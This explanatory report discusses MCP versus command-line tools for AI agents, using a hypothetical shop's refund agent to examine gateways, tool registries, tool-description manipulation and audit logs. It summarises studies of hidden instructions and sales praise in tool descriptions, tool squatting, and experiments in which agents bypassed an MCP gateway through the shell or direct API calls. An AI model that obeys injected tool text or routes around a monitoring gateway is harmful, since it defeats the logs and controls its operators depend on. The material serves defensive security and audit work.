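In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (April 2026), four of MCP's maintainers, from AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, discuss the challenge that command-line tools pose to MCP. Clare Liguori of AWS argues that MCP gives companies a control point, because it identifies traffic as coming from an agent and gives them a place to apply policy, authentication and a registry.

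The panel accepted that command-line tools suit local work where a user is present and the environment is restricted, but considered them too open-ended for many company systems. The maintainers' four employers all have a stake in MCP's success, but the maintainers didn't present it as complete protection. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said no single protocol would solve every security problem.

In a talk summarized in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*, Nick Cooper of OpenAI said of MCP and command-line tools, "You clearly want both." He thinks MCP helps mainly by making designers consider what a model should do with a service. An email service may have hundreds of operations, and a good server offers the few that users need. But Cooper also advises developers with an existing API to write either an MCP server or a command-line program around it. The benefit he describes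 comes from careful design, so a developer can get it without MCP.

The stronger argument for MCP in companies is that it can separate the people who control the tools from the people who build the agents. Haldar observes in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* that one team often runs the official MCP servers for the whole company while other teams build agents on top. A company could arrange this without MCP, for example with internal web services, but its teams would have to agree on their own format.

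The maintainers' distinction between supervised and unsupervised work fits the shop fairly well. The shop's developer can watch a coding agent work on a laptop and stop it if necessary. The customer-service agent handles money with nobody watching each step, so it needs stronger controls than the coding agent does.

### Cost and success on one software task

Alier Forment and colleagues tested the practical claims for both routes in August 2026. They gave every agent the same job in a private GitHub repository. Each agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a request to merge it, and report how many files a folder contained. The researchers then inspected the repository and checked the reported number instead of trusting the agent's claim to have finished.

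The researchers used five models and seven scaffoldings, their term for the complete program around a model, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They ran the task in five of the scaffoldings both with GitHub's MCP server, which offered 44 tools, and with only a shell and `gh`. The other two, pi and Tau, don't support MCP. They didn't test every combination. They later repeated the runs that used models hosted on their own hardware.

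| Set-up | Completed runs, main test | Completed runs, repetitions | Median input for a completed run, main test | Estimated spending lost on failed runs, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five scaffoldings, MCP server attached | 16 of 19 | 25 of 29 | 187,954 tokens | 12.9% |
| Same five scaffoldings, command line only | 16 of 19 | 25 of 29 | 119,916 tokens | 2.2% |
| pi and Tau, command line only | 8 of 8 | 11 of 12 | 14,660 tokens (pi); 16,459 tokens (Tau) | 0% |

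The two routes had the same success rate. MCP had the higher median input, but the medians combine different models. In the 13 cases where the same scaffolding and model completed the task by both routes, MCP needed between 0.43 and 29 times as much input as the other route, with a median of 0.93. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive because identical runs typically differed by a factor of about 1.5. The difference in lost spending is based on three failures in each group.

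The choice of scaffolding mattered much more. Even with no MCP server attached, the five scaffoldings that support MCP needed roughly 5 to 28 times as much input as pi and Tau. Those five are general-purpose programs that differ from pi and Tau in many ways, so MCP support may not be the cause.

One result partly supports dend's claim about loading tools on demand. A scaffolding called Hermes fetched MCP definitions when the model requested them, while the other four sent all 44 with each call to the model. Hermes used about a third as much input in its MCP runs, but it was the only scaffolding that worked this way, so other features may explain the difference.

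The format of a model's tools can also change its behavior. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered six models the same actions as either MCP tools or text commands in three simulated environments. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on household tasks, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands on web shopping. If the shop replaced a command with an MCP tool, it would need to test the agent again, even if the underlying code stayed the same.

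### Which route agents took

Before their main test, Alier Forment and colleagues ran a similar task on a public GitHub repository. GitHub's MCP server was connected in all 21 runs, but the agents could also reach the repository in other ways. The researchers checked which tools each agent called:

- Six runs used only MCP tools.
- Six completed the task entirely through shell commands.
- Six used both.
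- Three called no tools.

The researchers also count four runs that bypassed both interfaces and sent requests directly to GitHub's web API. Adding these to the groups above would give 25 runs, so the four presumably overlap with those groups.

A gateway in front of the MCP server would have received all the tool calls in six runs, some in another six, and none in the remaining nine. A security team relying on its log would have had a complete record of fewer than a third of the runs, although every agent had a working MCP connection.

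The researchers also tried a prompt that named the available interface and told the agent to use it. They report that this made no material difference, but don't give the numbers. The shop would have even less reason to rely on such an instruction, because its model can't tell which tools go through the gateway, while these agents could at least distinguish a shell from GitHub's MCP tools.

For the main test, the researchers closed the alternative routes. In the MCP runs, the server held its own credential and the shell had an empty configuration folder, so `gh` would fail if the agent tried it. The command-line runs had no MCP server, so it was nearly inevitable that all 25 of those with recorded tool calls used only the command line.

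The MCP runs are more informative because the agents still had a shell. Of the 17 with recorded tool calls, 11 used only MCP tools. Three also used shell commands, one also used a built-in note-taking tool, and two never called an MCP tool.

Not all six exceptions were attempts to get around the restriction. Taking notes doesn't affect GitHub, and some of the shell commands may only have handled local files. Still, the runs show that an agent may still use a shell after losing a credential. The shell then can't do anything that requires that credential, and that protection matters most for the shop's refunds.

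The two experiments differed in the type of repository as well as in credentials. The first used a public repository, which anyone can read without logging in, and the second used a private one. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change in behavior came from removing credentials.

Nine runs out of 21 also can't be used to estimate how often agents in production bypass a gateway. GitHub has a mature command-line program that models use well, so the shell was an unusually attractive alternative. The shop's refund service has no such program, and many customer-service agents have no shell. The agents in these runs also worked on a short task, with no attacker trying to influence them. Under different conditions, agents could bypass the gateway more or less often.

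A company could measure the rate for its own agents by giving them typical tasks in a test environment and recording their shell commands, direct network requests and MCP calls. Checking which MCP servers are connected wouldn't be enough, because the server was connected in all 21 of these runs.

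## Whether it matters who controls the tool descriptions an agent reads

Suppose the shop checks every refund, return label and shell command against a rule before it takes effect. The model still chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, and the shop's security team has written or approved few of them. The developer wrote the one for `issue_refund`, and the courier wrote the one for `create_return_label`.

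One argument for controlling tool descriptions is that a misleading one can lead an agent to make a permitted call that it had no good reason to make. A rule that only separates permitted calls from forbidden ones won't stop that call. Someone who prefers to control actions can argue that it doesn't matter who controls the descriptions, because a description can't send money and a rule that refuses a bad call does so whatever the model read beforehand.

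### One refund tool with two descriptions

Suppose the developer wants the agent to settle complaints faster and rewrites the description of `issue_refund`, but not its code:

| Version | Description that the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Refund a customer for one order, to the original payment method. Confirm the order number first. |
| Rewritten | The quickest way to settle any complaint. Refunds the full price of an order. |

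A customer writes that the lamp in order A-10442 arrived with a small scratch and asks what the shop can do. With the original tool description, the model might look up the order and offer a return label or a partial refund. With the rewritten description, it is more likely to refund the full 40 euros at once. The wording can affect which tool the model chooses, what it does first and what amount it enters.

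A ScopeGate policy like the one described earlier would allow this refund, because the order belongs to the customer and the amount is under the ceiling. The log entry would look the same as one for a refund on a lamp that arrived broken.

Even a neutral rewording of a tool's description can change how often a model uses the tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often three small models called the same tool under three wordings of its description. On one set of tasks, Phi-4 called it in 45%, 92% and 77% of attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 79% and 87%.

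The model often has little other information about a tool. According to *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026), half of the MCP tools in its collection have descriptions of ten tokens or fewer, about one short sentence, so adding a phrase can double a description's length.

### An experiment with praise

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether sales language affects which tool an agent chooses. Wang gave models one request and two tools, and required them to call exactly one. The tools' descriptions differed in a single factor, such as added praise, and Wang tested each pair in both orders. The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data.

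Praise that contained no checkable fact, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", made the models much more likely to choose a tool. Combining four kinds of praise in a description raised the share of trials in which the model chose that tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, had only about as much effect as a single superlative.

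Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise increased how often nano chose it from 16% to 51% of trials, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Nano had the most trouble when it had to convert units, as with a 300 MB file and tools with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB.

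The order of the list mattered too. When the two descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool about 72 points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second more often. Whoever assembles the tool list can therefore influence which tool the agent chooses just by reordering the list.

Wang calls the main results provisional because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise made no factual claims. The breakdown by type of limit was also not part of the original plan, and larger models may compare tools more carefully. But all five models in the exploratory test favored the sales text, and a warning in the system prompt noticeably changed the choices of only one, so a company can't count on such a warning to neutralize a description.

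### Four failures of tool definitions

The rewritten refund description is accurate about the code, though one-sided. Tool definitions can fail in at least four other ways, and a control that catches one kind of failure may miss the others.

A tool's description can misstate what its code does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found a trading tool that was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders without requesting approval. Such a mismatch can be deliberate, or it can happen when a developer describes a planned feature or changes the code and forgets to update the description.

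A description can also contain hidden instructions unrelated to the tool's job. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 98 cases that placed malicious instructions in different parts of the model's input. The five models trained specifically for tool use followed the instructions in 53% of cases when the instructions were in a tool's description, but in only 7% when they were in a tool's output. For the five general-purpose models, the figures were 46% and 17%. The two locations had separate sets of 50 and 24 cases, so part of the gap may come from differences between the cases.

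In the tests with altered descriptions, the malicious tool never ran. The attack succeeded when the model called a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker wanted. An investigator who searched only for calls to the malicious tool would find none.

Syed and Yasaei supplied the tool definitions without running an MCP server, so the effect doesn't depend on MCP and could also occur with locally defined tools. The attack success rates they measured are a poor forecast for real deployments, though. On a separate test set built from real MCP tools, attacks on the same ten models succeeded in 2% to 21% of cases, compared with 16% to 73% for the researchers' own altered descriptions.

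A tool's definition can change after someone has approved it. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an approved company server with a tool that combines sales data. An insider adds a sentence to the tool's description, claiming that it also sends a copy of the data to an outside backup service. The tool's code stays the same, but an agent that reads the new description may send the copy itself, in a separate call.

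Finally, two tools can have confusingly similar names or descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that this is a common defect of MCP servers and leads models to choose arbitrarily. If the shop moved its refund function behind the gateway but left the old copy in the agent's code, the model would have both `issue_refund` and `payments__issue_refund` to choose from. If the agent still held the payments key, either tool could issue the refund, but the gateway would record it only if the model chose `payments__issue_refund`.

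An attacker can create the same confusion on purpose. Narajala and colleagues call this tool squatting, by analogy with people who register web addresses that resemble a well-known company's. They define it as deceptively registering or representing a tool to mislead agents or exploit how they find tools.

All four failures can occur in a locally defined tool, but a remote server creates additional ways for them to happen:

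| Failure | How it can arise in a locally defined tool | What a remote server adds |
|---|---|---|
| Description misstates the code | Developer's error, or code that changed while its description didn't | The company may be unable to read the code |
| Hidden instructions | A compromised package, or text that the agent loads from a document or database | The server's operator can insert them without access to the company's files |
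| Change after approval | A new code release, an automatic package update or a reloaded document | The text can change while everything on the company's machines stays the same |
| Confusingly similar tools | A developer reuses a name from the framework or from a server | An impostor can imitate an entire trusted server |

The shop's courier tool has nearly all the risks in the right-hand column too, because its description comes from outside the company.

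### How often descriptions misstate the code

Shi and colleagues measured the first failure in 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. They built an automated checker that works as follows:

1. It finds each tool in the source code and extracts the name, schema and description that a model would read.
2. It collects the function behind the tool, the project's own helper functions down to three levels, and any sensitive operations, such as web requests.
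3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two opposite questions about this material. One asks whether the description and code are consistent, and the other whether they are inconsistent.
4. If the answers differ, a third prompt compares the two explanations and settles the verdict.

Asking the two opposite questions matters because a model's answer depends on how a question is worded. In a sample checked by hand, asking only the first question identified just 47% of the real mismatches. Asking the second identified all of them but also produced many false positives.

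The researchers extracted 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had both a description and code to compare. The checker judged the two inconsistent in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of the comparable tools and 9.9% of all those extracted. About 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The problem was concentrated, with 183 servers accounting for 60% of the cases.

The researchers checked 200 "inconsistent" and 200 "consistent" verdicts by hand and found eight errors in the first group and five in the second. On this balanced sample, the checker found 97% of the real mismatches. That figure doesn't apply to the full set, where "consistent" verdicts are about eight times as common as "inconsistent" ones. If 2.5% of all the "consistent" verdicts are wrong, as in the sample, the checker missed about 380 mismatches and found roughly 83% of the total. The corrected prevalence would be about 13% of comparable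 tools, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only five wrong "consistent" verdicts.

Most of these mismatches are not attacks, and many are probably harmless. In the largest group, 35%, the description overstates what the code can do. About a quarter involve side effects that the description omits, ranging from leftover temporary files to a PDF converter that is described as working locally but uploads the document to an outside service. The researchers don't estimate how many mismatches could cause serious damage.

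These results do not measure locally defined tools. Developers of public servers write for strangers, while a company's developer writes for one agent and can test the tool with it. The company's tool may also get less scrutiny, because nobody outside the team sees it. But one cause of mismatches also applies to local tools. MCP's Python software and Ding and Stevens's library for local functions can both use the comment inside a function as the tool's description, so a developer who updates the function but not the comment gives the model outdated text.

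No published study appears to have measured how often this happens to functions in an agent's own code. The nearest evidence concerns skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads from files. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports at least one inconsistency in 329 (67%) of 488 skills from GitHub. For *SkillConsist* (2026), human reviewers examined the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public collection, and judged 259 (52%) inconsistent.

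Skill definitions loaded from local files can still be inaccurate. But a skill can contain many claims, so it has more chances of a mismatch than a single tool, and these skills came from public sites. A mismatch on file need not cause harm when the agent runs, as the title of the first paper indicates. The shop would learn more by comparing the code of its own five tools with their descriptions than by applying any of these percentages to them.

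### Source review and registries

A reviewer can compare a local tool's description with its source code, but first has to find the tool. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes software that maps the dependencies in agent programs built on five Python frameworks. The map could help reviewers find functions that a scan of configuration files would miss. The software works less well when developers build their own structures instead of using a framework's standard ones.

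Automated review can also find problems that no single description reveals. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to issue refunds but given no tool that shows whether the returned item has arrived. Each definition might be accurate, but the agent would still lack a fact it needs.

Another option is to generate descriptions from the code instead of writing them by hand, as in TRUSTDESC, a proposal cited in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). Regenerating them at every release should prevent outdated text, but an accurate description wouldn't limit the refunds a function can issue. Source review also can't examine text that the agent loads later, such as the courier's document.

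A tool registry gives the company an approved copy to compare with what agents actually receive. In Narajala and colleagues' design, only administrators can register agents and tools, and only after a security review, approval by two people, or an automated check. Each tool has a trust score based on its version, known vulnerabilities and maintenance. Agents receive short-lived credentials when they need them. This design makes squatting harder because an attacker can no longer simply publish a tool under a trusted name.

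The design also makes administrators more powerful. In another example from the same paper, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner that secretly adds backdoors to the company's software. Requiring two people to approve a tool would make this harder. The paper argues from the design's principles, and its main examples are hypothetical, so it doesn't show how many attacks a registry would stop.

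A registry can also change how it presents tools to agents. Wang recommends that registries list capabilities and limits in separate fields, keep providers' sales text away from agents, and vary the order of tools. When such fields replaced prose that included praise, nano chose correctly between tools with numeric limits 88% of the time, up from 49%. Someone would have to verify the fields, or providers could exaggerate there instead.

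### Tool lists that depend on the caller's credentials

A gateway can filter the definitions that arrive from MCP servers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, propose strict rules for this. Their gateway stands in front of a company's application and returns only those tools that the caller's credentials currently allow. They define the visible tools for a registered agent *a* as:

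VisibleTools(*a*) = { *t* ∈ *T* : ReqScopes(*t*) ⊆ Scopes(*a*) and PolicyAllows(*a*, *t*) }

Here *T* is the set of all tools behind the gateway, and a scope is a named permission. The agent sees a tool only if it holds every scope the tool requires and no other policy hides it. If the shop gave its marketing agent permission to read orders, that agent would see `lookup_order`. The customer-service agent, which also has permission to send refunds, would see both `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`.

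Hiding a tool keeps its description from influencing agents that have no use for it. It also prevents someone who steals the marketing agent's key from learning which more powerful tools exist. But the gateway must still recheck permissions on every call and refuse a key as soon as an administrator revokes it, even if the agent has an old tool list.

OpenPort also covers calls that an agent is allowed to make but perhaps shouldn't. By default, a request to change something creates a draft for a person to review. For risky actions, the gateway can first compute the expected effect and return a hash of the tool, the arguments and that effect. It later rejects the action if the hash no longer matches. An optional check stops the action if the underlying record changed while the draft awaited review.

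At the shop, the full refund for the scratched lamp would become a draft, and an employee could offer a return label instead. Reviewing drafts takes staff time, so a policy can exempt some actions, preferably for a limited period.

Zhu and colleagues assume that agents can reach the application only through the gateway, and they don't claim to solve prompt safety in general. A locally defined `issue_refund` tool isn't in *T*, the set of tools the formula covers, so the formula can't hide its description. The formula also determines only who sees a description and doesn't establish whether it is true.

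### A proxy between the agent and the model

A locally defined tool bypasses the gateway, but the framework still has to send its definition to the model. A proxy on that connection can therefore read definitions from every route in one place. It could work like this:

1. The agent sends its model request to the proxy instead of the provider.
2. The proxy compares each tool definition in the request with the copy that the security team has approved for this agent.
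3. It removes any definition that is new or different, or refuses the whole request.
4. It adds the company's key for the model provider and forwards the request.
5. It checks the model's answer for calls to tools it removed, because the framework may still hold their code.

If only the proxy has the company's key, an agent can't use the company's account without going through the proxy. A developer could still bypass the proxy by using a personal account or running a model on the same machine, so the company would also need network rules and some control over where agents run.

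The proxy would detect the rewritten refund description because the text no longer matches the approved copy. It would not detect a change if the developer altered only the code. It also can't determine where a call will go.

Several kinds of tools would be only partly visible to the proxy. It can remove a hosted tool such as `web_search` from the request, but it may be unable to read the tool's definition, which the provider supplies. With hosted MCP, the provider fetches the definitions from the MCP server, so the request may contain only the server's address. Whether the proxy can read them afterwards depends on what the provider includes in its response.

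A proxy that examines only the request's tool list can miss tools that an agent loads on demand. The agents in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) can use more than 18,000 tools, but they start with two, one to search for tools and one to invoke them. The proxy would check only those two and could approve them both. The other descriptions appear later in the conversation as search results, and the name of the tool that actually runs is an argument of the invoking tool, so the proxy would have to inspect both the search results and that argument.

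Descriptions can also reach the model as ordinary prose. Zechner's browser scripts have no formal definitions, only a text file that explains how to run them from a shell. A proxy could search the conversation for such text, but it could not reliably tell a tool's instructions from other documents.

The four places where a company could control definitions differ mainly in whether they cover local tools and whether anyone there can examine the code:

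| Place of control | Does it cover locally defined tools? | Can it compare the description with the code? | Can it detect a later change in the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | Yes, if the text is in the source code | Yes | Only when someone reviews the code again |
| Registry | Only if the developer registers them | During the review before registration | Yes, if software compares live definitions with the registered ones |
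| Gateway's filtered list | No | No | Yes, for tools behind the gateway |
| Proxy in front of the model | Yes, if the definition is in the request's tool list | No | Yes, for the definitions it can read |

Source review and the proxy suit the shop's refund function best, because each covers something the other misses. A reviewer can check that the approved description matches the code, and the proxy can check that the model receives that description.

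### Permitted calls made for the wrong reason

The case for checking an agent's actions is strongest when the threat is hidden instructions. The altered descriptions in Syed and Yasaei's tests did harm only if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments. If those arguments included another customer's order number, a rule like ScopeGate's would block the call regardless of where the model got the number.

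Control over descriptions can't replace that rule, because malicious instructions can also come from an email, a web page or a customer's message. When tools were available, the models in these tests followed malicious instructions in the user's message even more often than those in tool definitions and outputs. A company that can implement only one control for its refunds should therefore apply it to the refunds themselves.

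But a rule can't block a call that the policy allows. If the rewritten description leads the agent to refund every customer with a small complaint, each refund can have a valid order number and an acceptable amount. A limit on total refunds would eventually stop the agent, but it would also block refunds to customers who deserve them. An agent also breaks no rule when it picks a praised tool that can't handle the task, as nano did in Wang's tests, or when it gives most of the shop's business to whichever courier writes the most flattering description.

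False descriptions can weaken the action checks too, because people rely on descriptions when they write the rules. An administrator who reads that a trading tool asks the user to approve every order may see no need for a second approval step. The agent could then use the tool that Shi and colleagues found to place orders that nobody had approved, and every call would comply with the policy.

Control over tool descriptions matters more when a permitted but mistaken call costs more. If an exaggerated description makes the agent call `lookup_order` too often, the shop pays for some extra database queries, but if it makes the agent call `issue_refund` too often, the shop loses money on each mistaken refund. Independent approval of description changes is therefore worth more for the refund tool than for the order lookup.

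## What access reviews and audit logs can show when some tools are unmediated

Six weeks after the shop refunded 40 euros for the broken lamp, an auditor asks it to account for the payment. The shop still has its original set-up, in which `issue_refund` is a function in the agent's own code and the payments key sits beside the agent. The auditor wants to carry out an access review, which examines what the agent is able to do, and to check the logs for what it did. She has five questions:

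- Which tools did the agent have?
- Which definitions did the model receive?
- Who authorized the refund?
- Under whose identity did the refund run?
- What changed as a result?

OpenPort, the gateway design by Zhu and colleagues, also logs what the agent attempted but was refused. Its minimum log entry has a reason code for each refusal and separate fields for the account that made a change and the person who approved it. If the shop logs only completed refunds, the auditor can't tell whether the agent first tried to send 4,000 euros.

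### One refund in four records

The auditor can consult the gateway's log, the framework's trace (its record of each run), the payments company's log, and the repository that holds the agent's source code.

| Question | Gateway log | Framework trace | Payments company's log | Source repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools did the agent have? | Only `lookup_order` | All tools in each request, if the trace keeps whole requests | Nothing | Tools written in the code, but not the operations in the courier's document |
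| Which definitions did the model receive? | At most, the one for `lookup_order` | The exact text, on the same condition | Nothing | The text of `issue_refund` in each version |
| Who authorized the refund? | Nothing | An approval, if the developer required one | Only that the key was valid | Who approved the function's code |
| Under whose identity did it run? | Nothing | The agent and the conversation | The shop's payments key | Where the function gets the key |
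| What changed? | Nothing | The result that the function returned | 40 euros sent back, with the time and a reference | Nothing |

An auditor can answer the most questions from the trace, but its contents depend on the developer. NorthCUA's recorder keeps calls to local and MCP tools together, while a simpler trace might contain only the tool's name and the time. The repository has every version of the refund description, but the auditor also needs a record of when each release went live to know which version the model received that day.

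Nobody authorized this particular refund. A colleague approved the function, the developer gave it a key, and the payments company accepted the key, but no person or rule compared the 40 euros with the order. The approval field is therefore correctly empty, but it would look the same if the shop had failed to record an approval. Even if all four records were complete, they wouldn't establish whether the shop owed the customer the money. To determine that, the auditor needs the price from the orders database and whatever evidence of the damage the customer sent.

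The records are much more useful if the auditor can connect them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain from source data to decision, action and effect, with minimum fields at each stage. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the credential. The entry also records which version of the policy allowed the call and how many times the plan has changed since the user approved it. An investigator could use such entries to find every refund made after the plan changed.

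At the shop, the simplest way to link the two records is by the refund number, which the payments company returns to the function. If the trace includes that number, the auditor can use it to match them. If it doesn't, she has to match them by amount and time, which is unreliable when several customers receive 40 euros on the same afternoon.

### Keys, approvals and tamper-evident logs

The payments company's log is the best evidence that the money moved, because the agent's developer can't edit it, but it is much weaker evidence of who moved it. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that fixed API keys do not prove identity, because any person or program with the key can use it. If the agent had used its shell to read the key and send the refund, the payments company's entry could look identical, but the trace would contain a shell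 command and no call to `issue_refund`.

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A separate payments key for the agent would rule out the accounts department as the source of the refund, but not the agent's own shell. NIST also recommends requiring callers to prove they hold a secret belonging to the token's rightful user. This makes a stolen token much less useful on another machine, but a shell on the same machine may still have access to both the token and the secret.

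Mediated calls can have identity problems too, as Snap discovered when its first central gateway lost track of which engineer had made a request.

Approval records need similar care because, as NIST warns, people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex. If the shop required an employee to approve each refund, the log would show that the employee clicked a button, but not that they looked at the order. The auditor could check how long the approvals took, since someone who approves fifty refunds in two minutes probably hasn't read the orders.

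*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes three ways to make logs hard to alter: linking entries by hashes (as Son's log does), using storage that only accepts new entries, and copying the hashes to a ledger that others can check. These methods make it hard for an attacker to erase evidence unnoticed, but they protect only entries that exist. If the refund function never writes an entry, the chain of hashes stays intact even though the log contains no refunds.

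A complete log also creates a privacy risk. It may contain the whole conversation, the customer's personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it attractive to thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting individual fields, limiting access to particular purposes and controlling how long the data is kept. Tool definitions are easier to store, because they don't normally contain customer data. The shop could keep every version in full and add a hash of the current version to each call's log entry. The auditor could then look up the definition the model had read without opening the customer's messages.

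### Coverage of 95% and coverage of zero

Suppose the agent made 10,000 tool calls last month. The gateway handled 9,500 of them, all order lookups. The other 500 were 200 refunds and a combined 300 return labels, web searches and shell commands.

| What the shop counts | Total | Through the gateway | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Calls | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Refunds | 200 | 0 | 0% |

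Any of these percentages would be accurate in a report to the shop's managers. The 95% is the least useful, because it mostly reflects how often customers ask about their parcels. If lookups doubled to 19,000 and nothing else changed, coverage by calls would rise to 97.4%, but the gateway would still have no record of any refunds.

The security team can't calculate the 95% from the gateway's log alone. The log contains 9,500 calls, so a team with no other source would divide 9,500 by 9,500 and report full coverage. The total has to come from records that don't depend on the gateway, such as the framework's traces for calls and the payments company's log for refunds.

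The auditor can also check the developer's traces against the payments company's log. Suppose the log lists 212 refunds under the agent's key, but the traces contain only 200. The other twelve might have come from the shell, from another program with the same key, or from runs in which tracing failed. The auditor can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, but she now has twelve refunds to investigate.

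Random sampling is a poor way to audit refunds. A sample of 100 entries from the gateway's log would contain no refunds. Even a sample of 100 from all 10,000 calls would contain only two on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. An auditor checking refunds should start from the list of refunds and trace each one back to the call that caused it.

This approach works for payments because another company counts them. If the model puts a customer's address into a web search, no money moves, and the model provider may hold the only record. In that case, the shop's count of such disclosures can be only as good as the logs the provider gives it.

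### Building an inventory of tools

An organization needs a list of its agents, with each agent's owner, access and model, before it can count their tools. It can then look for each agent's tools in the source code and in the requests sent to the model, and compare the tools it finds with the registry.

The shop can scan the code automatically. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, by an engineer whose team uses MCP in a multi-agent system, includes rules for Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns. The rules block a release if a tool passes its arguments to a shell unsafely. The shop could write similar rules to find the lines that turn a function into a tool, such as calls to the `tool()` helper in OpenAI's SDK.

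According to the article, its rules catch only common patterns, and a search for tools would have the same weakness. The search could miss a tool definition that the program assembles while running. It would find the line that loads the courier's document, but not the operations the document currently lists. It might also miss the shell, which came with the framework, unless someone wrote a rule for built-in tools.

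Collecting the definitions sent to the model, from full traces or a proxy, fills many of these gaps. The shop would obtain the courier's current text and the shell's definition. But the collection includes only what agents loaded during recording. A tool for cancelling bulk orders might not appear until December if the agent loads it only for that task. The collection also misses personal accounts and hosted tools, as the proxy does.

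The registry provides the approved version for comparison. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes that each entry include much more than the text the model receives:

- the tool's name and version
- its input schema and validation rules
- the kind of side effect it has
- the permissions it requires
- limits on how often agents may use it
- the checks to run before a call and the results to expect afterwards
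- what the log must record

For `issue_refund`, the entry could state that the tool moves money and that every call must be logged with the order number. The same proposal requires an admission step for tools that an agent discovers while running, so a new courier operation would need approval before use. Functions in the agent's own code don't need to be discovered, so the shop would have to run the admission step for them before each release.

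The InfoQ article describes a hash check for MCP servers, similar to the one in Microsoft's toolkit, that could also be used to compare live local definitions with the registry. The software sorts the tools and their fields into a fixed order before hashing them, so that reordering doesn't count as a change. If the hash differs from the stored one, the software compares the two versions, approves cosmetic changes automatically and sends the rest to a person.

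Automatically approving cosmetic changes saves reviewers from checking trivial edits, but its value depends on what counts as cosmetic. The article contrasts cosmetic changes with substantive changes to the schema. The developer's rewrite of the refund description left the schema unchanged, so software that checked only the schema would approve it. The sample code also compares each new version with the last approved one, so a series of small edits could add up to a large change that nobody had reviewed. For tools that move money, the shop should have a person review every wording change.

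A definition that appears in requests but not in the registry points to an unapproved tool. A registered tool that never appears in requests may be unused, or it may belong to an agent whose requests nobody collected. Comparing definitions cannot detect a change to a tool's code that leaves its definition the same, so it helps to also monitor what each server contacts and how much data it moves, as the InfoQ article advises. However, the article estimates that it takes two to three weeks of traffic to establish what is normal.

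The inventory should also include programs that can run tools without an agent. While assessing its own MCP set-up, the InfoQ author's team found a test program that anyone on the internal network could reach without logging in. Nobody had known it was open, and closing it took twenty minutes.

### AWS's maturity levels

Some organizations want a scale to judge their progress. AWS's *Tool integration and management practices* defines five levels:

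| Level | Registry of tools | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | None | Inconsistent, and separate for each tool |
| 2. Emerging | Lists owners and versions, though enforcement may be informal | Collected, but not in one place |
| 3. Defined | Agents find tools through a gateway or an equivalent registry | Enforced centrally |
| 4. Proactive | A tool must be registered before production use | Cover each tool's operation from end to end |
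| 5. Optimized | New tools must pass registry, protocol, policy and monitoring checks before any agent can call them | Feed back into the policies |

AWS applies each level to the whole organization, which could mislead the shop. The shop's order lookup has much of what level 3 requires, but its refund function is at level 1, and a single score would hide that difference. The shop would do better to rate each tool separately and focus mainly on the lowest rating among the tools that can do serious harm.

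Level 4 is the first level that would clearly catch the refund function, because its rule that only registered tools may enter production also applies to tools outside the gateway. The company has to check every release against this rule, or the developer could still ship the function without registering it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* uses a companion scale that places automatic detection of departures from the approved set-up at level 5. A company at level 4 on that scale could therefore still depend on people to notice an unregistered tool.

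From level 3 up, both scales are based largely on AWS's own products. AWS presents no data on whether companies at higher levels have fewer incidents or finish investigations sooner. The levels are a reasonable checklist, but an auditor shouldn't accept a high score as proof that the logs are complete.

### The EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system's operation. Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or put it into service under their own name, to keep the logs that they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who use the system, and requires them to monitor its operation and assign competent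 people to oversee it.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

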